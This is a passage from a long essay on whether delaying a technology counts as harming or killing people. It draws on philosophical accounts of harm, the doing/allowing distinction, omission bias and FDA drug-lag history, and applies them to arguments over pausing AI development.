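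Harm can also be measured from what others owe the woman. She may well have a claim against a company that promised her a place in its trial and then withdrew it, but a claim against an inventor who preferred other work is much harder to find. This agrees with most people's reactions, and with Aquinas, who limited the sin of omission to a good that is due. However, it makes the argument from delay circular. Critics want to say that the delay was wrong because it harmed her. But if it harmed her only because someone owed her the drug, they have to prove the debt first, and then they hardly need the word "harm". This measure also misses harms that violate no debt, since a person who shoots an attacker in self-defence harms him but is entitled to do it.

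Other philosophers define harm without comparing the person's life with any alternative. Elizabeth Harman holds that an action harms someone if it causes her to be in a bad state, such as pain, injury or early death. Matthew Hanser places the harm in the event of losing a basic good, such as sight, and not in the state that follows. A withheld golf club causes no bad state and takes away no basic good, so on either view Robin isn't harmed. The sick woman suffers and then dies, which any such account would count as bad, so whether the delay harmed her depends on whether it caused her suffering and death or only the disease did. People who accept that a missing treatment can cause a death will say that the delay harmed her.

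Her death is a hard case for Harman because being dead isn't painful, and it is bad for the woman mainly because of the life she would otherwise have had. Even calling her death "early" compares it with a later one. Gardner (2014) finds the non-comparative account of harming inadequate. *What it means for an event to harm* develops a mixed account, which requires a cause, as Harman's does, but compares the person with how she was before. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, reject both the counterfactual account and its causal rival in favour of a third analysis. No definition has won general acceptance, so the first premise of the argument from delay can't be defended simply by citing an agreed definition of harm.

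Suppose a regulator blocks a pill that would have given a healthy man a far better memory. On the counterfactual account, this harms him, perhaps a lot. But his memory is no worse than before, and an ordinary memory isn't a bad state, so he isn't harmed on the other accounts unless somebody owed him the pill.

A treatment that slowed ageing would be a more important example. If it let people live to 110, a man who dies at 85 because it came too late loses 25 years. Yet 85 is a normal age to die. If harm is measured from a normal lifespan, delay harmed the sick woman but not him. On the counterfactual account, it harmed him two and a half times as much as her. One could also regard ageing itself as a bad state, in which case the treatment is a cure like any other.

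Whether the victim ever finds out makes little difference. If the woman dies without having heard of the drug, she has still lost ten years, and her early death is just as bad as if she had known. Robin may never learn that Batman bought the clubs, but he still misses the games he would have enjoyed. The man with the ordinary memory may even be better off not knowing. If somebody tells him about the pill and he spends years regretting that he missed it, he is in a bad state for the first time, and on Harman's account the news is what harms him.

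### Two regulators who would both have refused

So far, a single decision has kept the drug from the woman. Suppose instead that the drug needs approval from two regulators, and that both refuse it for two years on the same day. If either had approved it, the other would still have blocked it and the woman would still have died. By the counterfactual definition, neither refusal harmed her, though together they shortened her life by ten years. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In Hanna's example, two bullets hit someone at the same instant, and either alone would have killed him.

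The most popular answer, which *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (2018) traces to Derek Parfit and Feit, is that events can harm a person together even if neither does alone. The events that together harm the woman are the smallest group such that she would have been better off if none of them had happened. Here that group consists of the two refusals. Requiring the smallest group excludes irrelevant events, like a third official's decision to go on holiday. Hanna adds that each refusal harms her in one respect just by belonging to this group, although neither harms her overall.

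The answer depends on the words "none of them". If just one regulator had approved the drug, the two refusals would also not have occurred together, and this would have been a smaller change to the world, but she would still have died. A defender of the idea has to insist on removing both refusals, which departs from the original instruction to look at the closest world. The departure is probably justified, since otherwise we have to say that she lost ten years without anything harming her.

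If the second regulator would have refused only after the first had approved, this is a case of preemption, in which one cause acts before another can. Bradley imagines that Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack deprives him of only a moment of life, so the counterfactual account implies that it does him almost no harm. Bradley regards this as a serious objection to the account, but admits that Batman would probably not care which killed him.

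AI companies can use the same reasoning as regulators. A company that releases a dangerous model may say that a competitor would have released one anyway, so its own release made nobody worse off. Anyone who accepts or rejects this excuse from a company should do the same when a regulator says that another regulator would have made the same decision.

A related puzzle arises when the regulator would otherwise have done something worse. Suppose it delays a drug for two years but would otherwise have banned it for ten. Compared with the ban, the delay benefits every patient who survives the two years. Hanna discusses a violent version, in which a man chokes a philosopher but would have dismembered him if he hadn't taken anger-management classes. The definition implies that the choking benefited the philosopher. For free acts, Hanna proposes a comparison with the closest world in which the person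 does nothing of that type, where the type is set by the person's most basic intention. The man wanted to hurt the philosopher, so the choking should be compared with not hurting him at all. If the regulator's basic aim was to keep an unproven drug off the market, the delay should be compared with letting the drug be sold, and it harms those who would have lived longer with the drug.

Philosophers disagree about which alternative an act should be compared with. Alastair Norcross thinks the context of a conversation settles this, and *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against his view. Thieme's *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* limits the comparison to alternatives that bear on the practical question at hand. The choice of alternative could decide whether an AI pause harms anyone, since a pause may lead to more deaths than unrestricted development but fewer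 than a permanent ban.

### People who would not otherwise have been born

The sick woman was alive when the regulator refused the drug, so there was someone the refusal could harm. With a long delay, it is less certain that there is such a person. Parfit explains in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* that which people come to exist depends on when their parents conceive them. Had your mother conceived a month later, the child would have grown from different cells and would not have been you. Even small disturbances can change the timing of conception. Parfit mentions that the British miners' strike of 1974 ended television an hour early each night and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. The effects of a large policy change spread until, perhaps two centuries later, nobody alive would have been born without it. He doubts that many people alive today would exist if nobody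 had invented railways.

Suppose a long delay in developing advanced AI moves the cure for a disease from 2130 to 2180, and a man born in 2110 dies of the disease in 2170. Without the delay, his parents would probably never have met, or would have had a different child, because advanced AI would presumably change daily life at least as much as railways did. So he isn't worse off than he would have been, as long as his life was worth living. On the counterfactual account, the delay did not harm him or anyone else in his position. This is the non-identity problem, in which a choice can seem clearly bad because of what later people suffer, yet be worse for none of them.

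Parfit imagines two medical programmes, with money for only one. In the first, doctors test pregnant women for a condition that would handicap the child and treat those who have it. In the second, they test women before pregnancy for another condition, which causes the same handicap but always passes within two months, and advise those who have it to wait. Either programme would mean 1,000 more children a year born without the handicap. If the government cancels the first, the children born handicapped would otherwise have been healthy. This isn't true if it cancels the second, because their mothers would have had different children by waiting. Parfit thinks the two programmes are equally worthwhile. He concludes that a choice can be wrong without a victim, and suggests that it is bad if the people who live are worse off than those who might have lived. He admits that this principle is unfamiliar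 and that he has no adequate reply to someone who rejects it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, some philosophers, including David Boonin, accept that such choices are not wrong, provided the resulting lives are worth living. Others try to show that a choice can harm someone without making him worse off. Harman's account has an advantage here because it implies that the delay harmed the man who dies in 2170 if it caused his bad state, even though he owes his existence to the delay. Gardner rejects non-comparative accounts of harm but thinks an answer based on harm may still be possible.

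Critics of delay who follow Parfit can still count the losses of later generations, but only as a worse outcome, not as harm to people whom the delay made worse off. A person-affecting view counts only what is good or bad for particular people, while an impersonal view also counts the good of people who may or may not come to exist. The choice between these views affects far more than this case.

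The non-identity problem also means that some damage caused by haste would not count as a harm to anyone. In another of Parfit's examples, a community chooses a risky energy policy, enjoys a higher standard of living for two centuries, and then suffers a catastrophe that kills thousands of people. None of them would have existed under the safe policy, so the risky policy was not worse for any of them. The same would be true of a hasty AI policy whose damage appeared only after two hundred years. But a disaster twenty years from now would mostly kill people who are already alive, and it would harm them as clearly as the regulator harmed the sick woman.

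### Which forgone benefits count as harms

On most accounts, a person who is already ill is harmed if somebody stops an existing treatment that would otherwise have reached her. Feinberg's followers require that she had a claim to the treatment, and Harman's that stopping it caused her death, but ordinary versions of the case meet both conditions. If two regulators stopped it together, she is still harmed, and the only doubt is how much of the harm to attribute to each. Few accounts count it as a harm when nobody invented the treatment. Even the counterfactual account does so only if some event made the difference.

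Only the counterfactual account implies that a healthy man is harmed by missing out on better memory, or that a patient is harmed by losing the two extra years a drug would have given him because a company replaced it with a slightly worse one. It is also the only account on which people who die of a curable disease are not harmed by a delay that changed who was born. An AI that cured diseases, slowed ageing and raised incomes for generations would produce benefits of all these kinds, so anyone who calls the total loss from a delay a harm must first choose one of these accounts and accept its implications, including those for the golf clubs case.

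## Whether blocking a technology is an act or an omission

Suppose that going without the drug did harm the woman who died in the autumn. Her disease killed her, and the people who could have brought her the drug sooner did not give her the disease. The second premise of the argument from delay still holds them responsible for her death, as if they had caused it. Most people resist this because they think doing harm is worse than letting it happen.

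According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, illustrates this with a rescuer driving two badly injured men to hospital. He passes a third man, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If he stops to help, the first two will die, and most people think he may drive on. In a second case, the boulder is blocking the road, and he can get through only by pushing it onto the trapped man. If he does, one man dies and two live, as before, but pushing the boulder seems wrong. Woollard thinks that without the doctrine, morality would either let us kill to protect our own projects or demand constant sacrifices to save other people.

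### Where Foot and Quinn draw the line

The modern debate began with a 1967 article by the British philosopher Philippa Foot, who thought of a death as the end of a sequence of events. In her view, a person does harm if he starts the sequence or keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped. He merely allows harm if he removes an obstacle that would have stopped the sequence, or fails to stop it himself. Foot's distinction is therefore different from the one between acting and not acting. Removing an obstacle is an action, yet it only allows harm, and an actor who spoils a play by not turning up does harm without acting.

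Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, held instead that a person does harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is a failure to act. In his example, a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace rushes off one day to save some friends, and the neighbour dies. Rushing off matters to the death only because it explains why he didn't refuel the furnace, so on Quinn's account he allowed the death.

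Both philosophers base the moral difference on rights. A negative right is a right against interference, and a positive right is a right to be helped. They hold that negative rights are harder to override. Quinn argued that your body is yours only if your say over it can outweigh other people's greater need. If others could injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would in effect belong to the community. This explains well why nobody may push the boulder, but its implications for a drug that the woman never had are less clear.

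On either account, the inventor who prefers other work and the funder who declines to pay allow the woman's death. But Quinn and Foot, the two best-known defenders of the distinction, seem to disagree about the regulator, whose case matters most to the argument from delay. Forbidding a sale is an action, so Quinn's account seems to imply that the regulator did the harm. On the usual reading of Foot, the regulator allowed the harm, because it neither started the disease nor kept it going, and at most removed an obstacle.

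### The case against the distinction

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels described two men who each want their young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels argued that if Smith is no worse than Jones, then killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and most killings are worse only because of other factors, such as the killer's motive. In *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979), he called this the Equivalence Thesis and admitted that it was radical.

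The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* collects several replies. Scott Hill points out that Smith never had the option of merely letting the boy die. Someone who found the boy drowning and chose to hold him under would seem worse than either man. Frances Kamm imagines that killing the man to blame could bring the boy back to life. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith for this purpose, but not Jones.

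Quinn's reply is the most useful one here. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as an unjustified break-in by a neighbour. Similarly, letting die may be easier to justify than killing even if the two are equally bad when unjustified. The bathtub cases could then show that a regulator who blocks a drug out of spite is as bad as a killer, but not how strong a reason a well-meaning regulator needs to block one.

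Jonathan Bennett accepted the distinction between killing and letting die but denied that it matters morally. On his account, a person let someone die if most of the ways he could have moved at the time would have led to the death; otherwise, he killed them. Described this way, the difference hardly seems to have any moral weight. Bennett suggested that people care about it because killing is usually easy to avoid, while saving someone can be difficult or expensive. He thought that killing is no worse than letting die when the two are equally hard to avoid.

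His test gives a plainly wrong answer in a case invented by Frances Howard-Snyder. An assassin called Sassan shoots Victor, but a second assassin is watching and would have fired if Sassan had hesitated. Victor would have died almost no matter what Sassan did, so the test implies that Sassan merely let him die.

Bennett's point about difficulty still holds despite this objection, and it applies differently to each of the people who delayed the drug. To get it to the woman in time, the inventor would have had to give up years of her life and the funder many millions of dollars, while the regulator only had to sign an approval. If omissions are excusable because rescue requires a large sacrifice, the regulator can't use that excuse, whether or not a ban counts as an omission. The regulator needs a different excuse, such as the danger to other patients if the drug turns out to be unsafe.

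### Preventing someone else's rescue

McMahan, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, examines cases in which somebody removes what is keeping another person alive. A man jumps from a burning building towards a safety net that a firefighter has just put up. If the man's enemy drags the net away, the enemy kills him. But if the firefighter moves the net to catch two people jumping from another building, he only lets the man die. The physical act is the same, but McMahan argues that the firefighter withdraws his own aid before it takes effect, whereas the enemy interferes with aid that somebody else has provided.

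To test whether the enemy's malice is misleading us, Woollard changes the case so that the person who takes the net wants to save his wife from a nearby fire. She still sees a marked difference between taking his own net and taking the jumper's, though his motive is the same in both cases. Samuel Rickless disagrees. He thinks that removing a net always allows harm rather than doing it, and that a passer-by who moved the net to save five people would merely let one person die. A regulator who blocks a drug to protect other patients is more like that passer-by than like the enemy.

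Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, concludes that whether blocking a protection does harm or allows it depends on who the protection belongs to. Suppose your accountant is mistakenly about to sign away a tenth of your income, which would save a starving village, and you phone to stop him. Because the money is yours, you allow the villagers to die. If it were theirs, stopping the payment would do them harm. In her view, something belongs to a person only if others mostly have to leave it alone and the owner mostly doesn't have to make it available to them. She adds in a note that something owned by a third party counts as the victim's if the owner intends the victim to use it. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, reviews her later book, in which a protection also counts as the victim's if the victim has a claim to it that isn't based on need.

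By this test, a ban on selling a finished drug probably does harm, because the company owns the drug and wants patients to use it, and the regulator stops them. But the company wants patients to pay, so the ban takes less from someone who could never have afforded the drug. The cases also differ because the net was already in place under the jumper, while the drug was still in a warehouse. That second difference may not matter much, since someone who trips a firefighter running up with a net has surely done more than a bystander who just watches.

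Matthew Hanser puts such cases in their own category, preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is a way of doing harm, but no worse than letting die if other things are equal, which they are not when the victim needs something that doesn't belong to the person who interferes. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland also use a third category, removing a barrier to harm. They think a person should sacrifice more to avoid doing this than to avoid merely letting harm happen, but less than to avoid doing harm directly. On that view, a regulator needs a stronger reason to block a drug than a funder needs to refuse to pay for it, but a weaker one than the regulator would need to poison somebody.

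This reasoning may be circular. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), by Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, argues that an appeal to ownership relies on a hidden moral judgement. We first decide that the firefighter may take his net, and then describe what he did as letting die because he was entitled to do it. Persson and Savulescu propose a neutral test, under which you let something happen if it would also have happened had you made no decision. By this test, a man who unplugs his own life-support machine from a patient causes the death, even if he had every right to unplug it. They don't think this makes it wrong, because they reject the view that killing is worse than letting die. This helps explain why Savulescu was so ready to hold people responsible for deaths from delayed research.

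### Who acts when the law already forbids

By the neutral test, a drug regulator that withholds approval merely lets the patients who need the drug die. In most countries, a company may not sell a new drug until the regulator approves it, so patients go without it if the officials make no decision. With AI, companies may generally train a new model unless a law prohibits it, so a pause would require someone to act. It would be strange if a two-year delay were an omission in medicine and an act in AI only because the two laws started from opposite defaults.

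An official who never opens a drug's file keeps it from patients only because the state will punish anyone who sells it. The legislature made that threat and the courts enforce it, so the state stops a willing seller even if the official does nothing. A ban is therefore best understood as an act of the state, however old the ban is.

A puzzle from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is relevant to old bans. A woman puts poison in a teapot in the morning, and her victim will drink from it in the afternoon unless she warns him. Keeping quiet seems worse than an ordinary failure to help, though it isn't a second killing. If she could either warn him or save five strangers from drowning, it seems she ought to warn him. Legislators who learn that people are dying because of their ban are in a similar position. If the ban counts as doing harm, they have a stronger duty to repeal it than to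 pay for a new cure.

The inventor and the private funder haven't stopped anybody, so their delays remain omissions. A public funder is slightly different, because patients may have some claim on money the state raised for their treatment. The developer with the full warehouse owns the drug, and on Woollard's account it allows harm by keeping it. It may still act wrongly, since Blair reports that Woollard thinks people must sometimes make substantial sacrifices for strangers in an emergency, and waiting for a better price is a poor reason to withhold the drug. If the developer also uses its patent to stop a rival from supplying the drug, it prevents a rescue, much as the regulator does.

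A law that blocks AI could count as either doing harm or allowing it. Suppose a government forbids a hospital to use a system that already diagnoses patients well. The government has stopped help that particular people were about to receive. A law against training a larger model intervenes much earlier, when any cure is still several uncertain steps away. Woollard notes that we don't usually say a person has done harm if the route to it depends on unlikely coincidences or runs wholly through someone else's independent choices. Deaths that a cure would have prevented might still be a terrible loss, but it is much harder to say that the government did harm to those people by passing the law.

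### Whether "murder" is the right word

Even if a ban is an act that does harm, Andreessen's charge of murder doesn't follow, because a person can kill by accident or in self-defence without committing murder.

Murder normally involves an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, although some legal systems also include extreme recklessness. A regulator that delays a drug wants to keep patients safe or to see better evidence, and its plan doesn't depend on anyone dying. But an official who held up the drug to inherit from a patient might deserve to be called a murderer, even if he had only left a form unsigned, just as Jones seems to deserve it for letting his cousin drown in the bath.

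The regulator does foresee deaths, about 2,000 if the drug works. But governments routinely make choices that they expect to lead to deaths. A minister who sets a speed limit of 70 miles an hour instead of 60 can expect more people to die on the roads, but he isn't considered a murderer. Because he foresees the deaths, he has to justify the choice, but foresight alone doesn't determine what kind of act it is.

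The disease is the most obvious cause of the woman's death. The regulator's refusal is also a cause in the broad sense that she would have lived without it. But in that sense, a person who forgets to water a plant causes its death, and an investor who could have paid for a trial but bought a house instead causes the woman's. An accelerationist who wants to blame the regulator but not the investor needs a narrower idea of causation, which brings back the disagreement over removing barriers.

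It also matters what the victim was owed. Many people would say that a mother who lets her baby starve has killed it, though she did nothing, because she owed the baby food. Strangers who don't send money to a famine owe the victims less, if anything, and as the Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Killing and letting die* (2001) observes, they don't consider themselves murderers. Whether people use the word "murder" in these cases probably depends on their moral judgement. Woollard says many would call it murder if a man took his own net away from a falling person merely to protect its expensive frame, although on her account he only allowed the death. Fiery Cushman and colleagues found in experiments that moral appraisal affects whether people classify behaviour as doing or allowing. Someone who already thinks AI regulation is indefensible may find "murder" an accurate description, but the word gives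 nobody else a reason to agree.

Most delays fail at least one of these tests, and an honest regulatory delay fails the test of intention. Such a delay could still be wrongful, reckless or negligent. It might be all three if the regulator ignored good evidence for years because approval would be embarrassing.

### A right to buy from a willing seller

Defenders of regulation can reply that nobody has a right to the results of other people's research. The sick woman had no right to make the inventor work on her disease, because such a right would put the inventor's time and talents at the disposal of whoever needed them most. Nor did being ill entitle her to a share of the funder's money. If she had no right to the drug, they can argue, the regulator took nothing that belonged to her.

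This argument works well against a patient who blames the inventor. But a patient who blames the regulator can admit that nobody had to invent the drug or sell it to her, and still object to being kept from a company that wants to sell it. Similarly, I have no right to be invited to your dinner, but a stranger who bars your door after you invite me wrongs both of us. The patient's right against such interference would be a negative right, the kind that Foot and Quinn consider stronger.

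People disagree about how far such a right extends. In a case brought by the Abigail Alliance, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2007 that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to experimental drugs that have passed only the first stage of human trials. The group took its name from Abigail Burroughs, a student who died of cancer after failing to get such drugs. Patients could still have a moral right to these drugs, but it would have limits too. A patient can't meaningfully consent to buy a drug if the seller has hidden its side effects, and one purpose of a trial is to find out what the drug does.

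Her right would also be weaker if the sale endangered other people. When she takes an unproven cancer drug, she bears most of the risk herself. If the drug could start an epidemic, her consent would not be enough to justify the sale. People who want to slow AI believe that its most powerful versions pose a similar danger to others. If they are right, agreement between buyer and seller isn't enough to justify selling those versions either. But if the danger is small, the state needs some other reason to block the sale.

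Someone waiting for AI to discover a cure has a weaker claim than either patient, because there isn't yet a drug or a seller. A current customer of an AI company could object to losing a service that the company wants to provide. The person waiting for a cure can only object that the law made it less likely that someone would one day have one to sell her.

### If only the outcome counts

Consequentialists judge choices by their results, so they treat all four ways of causing the delay alike and can skip most of these questions. McMahan's examples do much to separate killing from letting die, but he had doubts about how important the difference is. He found it hard to believe that, in a choice between killing one person and letting two die, how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than a whole human life.

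Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues for faster AI on largely consequentialist grounds. He is unpersuaded by the distinction between causing harm and allowing it, and he gives weight both to people alive now and to the long-term good of all beings whose welfare counts. He thinks faster AI would clearly help people alive now, but that nobody can confidently say whether it would be good or bad in the very long run. He concludes that speeding up AI is acceptable with adequate safety measures, and concedes that his case depends largely on the risk being low.

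Barnett has also compared regulations that pause AI to holding a gun to a surgeon's head mid-operation. He considers this quite different from merely choosing not to advance medicine, and thinks the difference matters for blame. The comparison seems to rely on something close to the distinction he rejects. He might answer that blame is a tool, and that blaming people who obstruct progress does more good than blaming everyone who fails to contribute to it. The surgeon is also a special case. A surgeon who chose to walk out mid-operation would harm the patient too, because by then the patient has a claim on the surgeon.

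A consistent consequentialist can hold a regulator responsible for deaths from delay, but must apply the same standard to everyone. By that standard, a venture capitalist who buys a yacht when he could save lives by paying for malaria nets is no less at fault than the regulator. Rachels accepted similar conclusions about famine. Few accelerationist investors do, and the rest need some version of the distinction between doing and allowing to explain why only the regulator is at fault.

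### Omission bias and the reversal test

Some psychologists think the preference for omissions is a bias. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept for their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's survival should have accepted any rate below 10 in 10,000. Many set a much lower limit, about 5 on average. A parent with that limit would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000, leaving the child with a 10 in 10,000 risk of dying from the flu. Participants answered similarly when they imagined making policy for many children. Some explained that they would be responsible for deaths from the vaccine but not for deaths from the flu.

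Later evidence is mixed. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb criticized how these experiments measured reluctance, and their own vaccination studies, published in 2003, found little sign of a general bias. They thought the regret people expected to feel explained their choices better. Baron and Ritov responded in 2004 with new experiments in which some people showed the bias and others didn't. In 2020 Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated a related 1991 experiment with 313 participants, using a scenario in which a tennis player's opponent eats something the opponent is allergic to. People again judged it worse to cause the harm by acting than by keeping silent. So the asymmetry in moral judgement has held up better than the claim that most people would turn down a safer vaccine.

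Some philosophers also suspect that the distinction between doing and allowing rests on a confusion, in which people treat a loss as worse than a missed gain. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found this confusion in an experiment about a disease that threatens 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 percent preferred the certain option. When the same option was worded as 400 people dying, only 22 percent chose it. Kamm answers with a case in which everyone faces a loss. You are driving five healthy people to hospital for an anti-venom they will soon need, and can get there in time only by running over a sixth, who is also healthy. It still seems wrong to run him over.

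Defenders of the distinction can also agree that the reluctant parents made a mistake. The doctrine is meant to stop us from sacrificing one person for the sake of others, but in the vaccine case the same child faces both risks, and the vaccine makes that child safer. A regulator who worries more about deaths a new drug might cause than about deaths from delaying it may be making the same mistake, at least when the patients who would take the drug are the ones who would die without it. But a risky AI system could kill people who never agreed to use it and would have gained nothing from it, and the vaccine experiments don't show that objecting to this is a bias.

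In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect a related error, preferring the way things are now just because they are that way. Under the test, anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase something should consider whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If both seem bad, they should explain why the present amount is about right. If they can't, they should suspect that they only prefer what they are used to. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to proposals for raising human intelligence. They accepted that there can be good reasons to keep the present amount, such as the burden or risk of changing it.

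For the drug, the test is to imagine that patients already have it and someone wants to withdraw it for two years to run another trial. If that seems outrageous but a two-year wait for approval seems sensible, there should be a reason for the difference. Part of the reason may be that years of use have shown the drug to be fairly safe, or that patients have come to rely on it. Without such a reason, the wait should seem about as bad as the withdrawal.

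In the AI debate, the test helps accelerationists less than they might hope, because neither side thinks the present speed is ideal. Andreessen thinks faster would be better and slower worse, and supporters of a pause think the reverse. The test mainly challenges people who would oppose any change of pace but can't say why today's is right. Omission bias could also work against either side. Officials who fear blame for acting will tend to wait too long to approve a new drug, which is illegal until they do, but the same fear would lead legislators to regulate AI too little, since an AI company may proceed until someone stops it.

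## What past delays in medicine, crops and energy cost

A drug regulator can approve a drug that is useless or dangerous, which statisticians call a type I error, or it can refuse or delay a drug that works, a type II error. If it demands more evidence, it makes the first mistake less often and the second more often. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, a critique of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), illustrates this tradeoff with round numbers. Faster approval might lead to hundreds of extra deaths from bad drugs, but patients would still be better off overall if good drugs then saved thousands. A list of people who died waiting for good drugs therefore doesn't prove that the regulator is too strict, because it leaves out the people who were protected from bad ones.

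Nobody can identify the people who die because a good drug is late, unlike the victims of a bad one. The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that these people lie in an "invisible graveyard". He thinks this gives the FDA a reason to delay, because bad drugs get it into more trouble than late ones. Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* quotes a similar complaint from Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the 1970s. Schmidt couldn't find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing approvals were too frequent to count. Viscusi and Zeckhauser, in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (2015), also think the FDA worries too much about errors of commission, a form of omission bias that the fear of blame makes worse.

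Regulators also face pressure to approve drugs, because companies lobby for approval and patients sometimes organise. In October 1988, AIDS activists blockaded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Knowing that regulators have a motive to delay isn't enough to work out how many people died as a result. That requires an estimate of what would have happened without the delay, and most of the disputes are about this estimate.

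### The drug lag after 1962

Until 1962, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug for lack of evidence that it was safe. That year, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments abolished the deadline, required companies to prove that a drug worked, and gave the FDA control over how they tested it on people. Companies introduced about 41 drugs with new chemical formulas a year between 1951 and 1962, but about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Critics called the slowdown the drug lag. According to an article for the Cato Institute, developing a drug cost an estimated $24 million by 1976, at least ten times as much as in the early 1960s.

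Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to work out how much of the fall was due to the law. He fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

new drugs per year = a + b × prescriptions sold + c × spending on doctors − k × new drugs already introduced

The equation uses logarithms of average prescriptions and average spending. The averages are from about two years earlier because a drug then took about two years to develop. The last term is negative because companies have less reason to add new drugs when they already have many to sell. When Peltzman put in the figures for the years after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies introduced. He attributed the whole difference to the law. As a check, he compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. The United States introduced 13 percent more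 new drugs than Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many as Britain in 1966–71.

Some of the missing drugs would presumably have been useless. To estimate how many, Peltzman checked whether buyers before 1962 had abandoned new drugs after trying them, and found that they mostly hadn't. Drugs launched in 1960–62 held 8.3 percent of their markets after one year and still held 8.3 percent after four. He inferred that patients wasted only about $0.4 million on a year's useless new drugs in the first year of sale, whereas the drugs that the law kept from them would have been worth about $42 million a year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a permanent benefit of that size is worth $42 million / 0.10 = $420 million. After adjustments, he put the net loss at $330 million to $400 million for each year the law was in force, equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions. He cautioned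 that these figures were only orders of magnitude.

*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) presents Peltzman's study as part of the evidence that the FDA "kills and harms, on net". But Peltzman measured money, not lives, and left drug safety to a longer study. His method also assumes that doctors and patients learn within four years whether a drug works. They probably do with a painkiller, but no single doctor sees enough patients to tell whether a drug prevents heart attacks, so steady sales of such a drug don't show that it works. Peltzman also examined the judgement of hospitals and expert panels and reported that his conclusion held, but experts would have had the same difficulty if nobody had run a good trial.

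The main dispute is over whether companies would have kept introducing 41 drugs a year without the law. Peltzman's equation rests on only 15 years of data, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law. The equation explains that fall by changes in the market and the stock of existing drugs, but researchers may instead have already made the easiest discoveries. The productivity of drug research also fell in Britain during the 1960s, though less than in the United States, which suggests that the law was only part of the cause.

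The usual example of lives lost to the drug lag is beta blockers, which slow the heart and protect many people with heart disease. Britain approved them about three years before the United States, and Pandolfi suggests that around 30,000 Americans may have died as a result. The estimate assumes the drugs would have saved about 10,000 Americans a year from the start. But doctors first used them for irregular heartbeat and chest pain, and large trials did not show until 1981 that they improve survival after a heart attack. American doctors with earlier access might not have known to give them to the patients who would have benefited most.

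### Thalidomide and drugs approved too early

Companies in Germany and dozens of other countries sold thalidomide as a sedative from 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. About 10,000 babies had malformed limbs or other severe damage. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly asked the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. She held up the drug from September 1960 until the danger became known late in 1961. The delay probably spared thousands of American children.

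The thalidomide scandal helped Congress pass the 1962 law, but as Peltzman points out, the FDA had kept the drug off the market under the old law. The case is good evidence for making companies prove that a drug is safe, but much weaker evidence for making them prove that it works, which was the main requirement the new law added. In his longer study, which Reason summarized, Peltzman also weighed the benefit of preventing a disaster like thalidomide against the harm of two more years of testing, and still concluded that the law did more harm than good.

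In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, a faster route to market for drugs against serious diseases. A company can sell a drug after showing an early sign of benefit, called a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour. It must find out afterwards whether patients live longer or better. Using surrogates can save a lot of time. The economists Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that blood cancers attract more research partly because they have good surrogates and so need shorter trials. They estimated that American patients diagnosed with other cancers in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because those cancers need longer trials.

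But surrogates can mislead. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. A larger trial found in 2019 that it didn't work, but the agency didn't withdraw approval until 2023. Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, received accelerated approval in 2021. In the follow-up trial, patients who took it typically lived about 20 months, compared with 25 for patients on another drug. The difference could have been due to chance, but it gave doctors no reason to keep prescribing Pepaxto, and the FDA withdrew its approval in 2024.

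*Peltzman Revisited*, by the economist Casey Mulligan, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits", although companies had first tested those vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers. Even thalidomide won FDA approval for multiple myeloma in 2006, with strict precautions against pregnancy. Few people would accept its risks to sleep better, but a patient with a fatal cancer may reasonably do so.

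### A standard of proof that depends on the disease

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, turned this thought into a calculation. Every drug trial has a threshold, which is the chance that a useless drug will pass by luck. The usual threshold is 2.5 percent. A stricter one keeps out more useless drugs but also more good ones, unless the trial gets bigger. Isakov and colleagues look for the threshold with the lowest expected harm:

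expected harm = P(useless) × α × H + P(works) × (1 − power) × B

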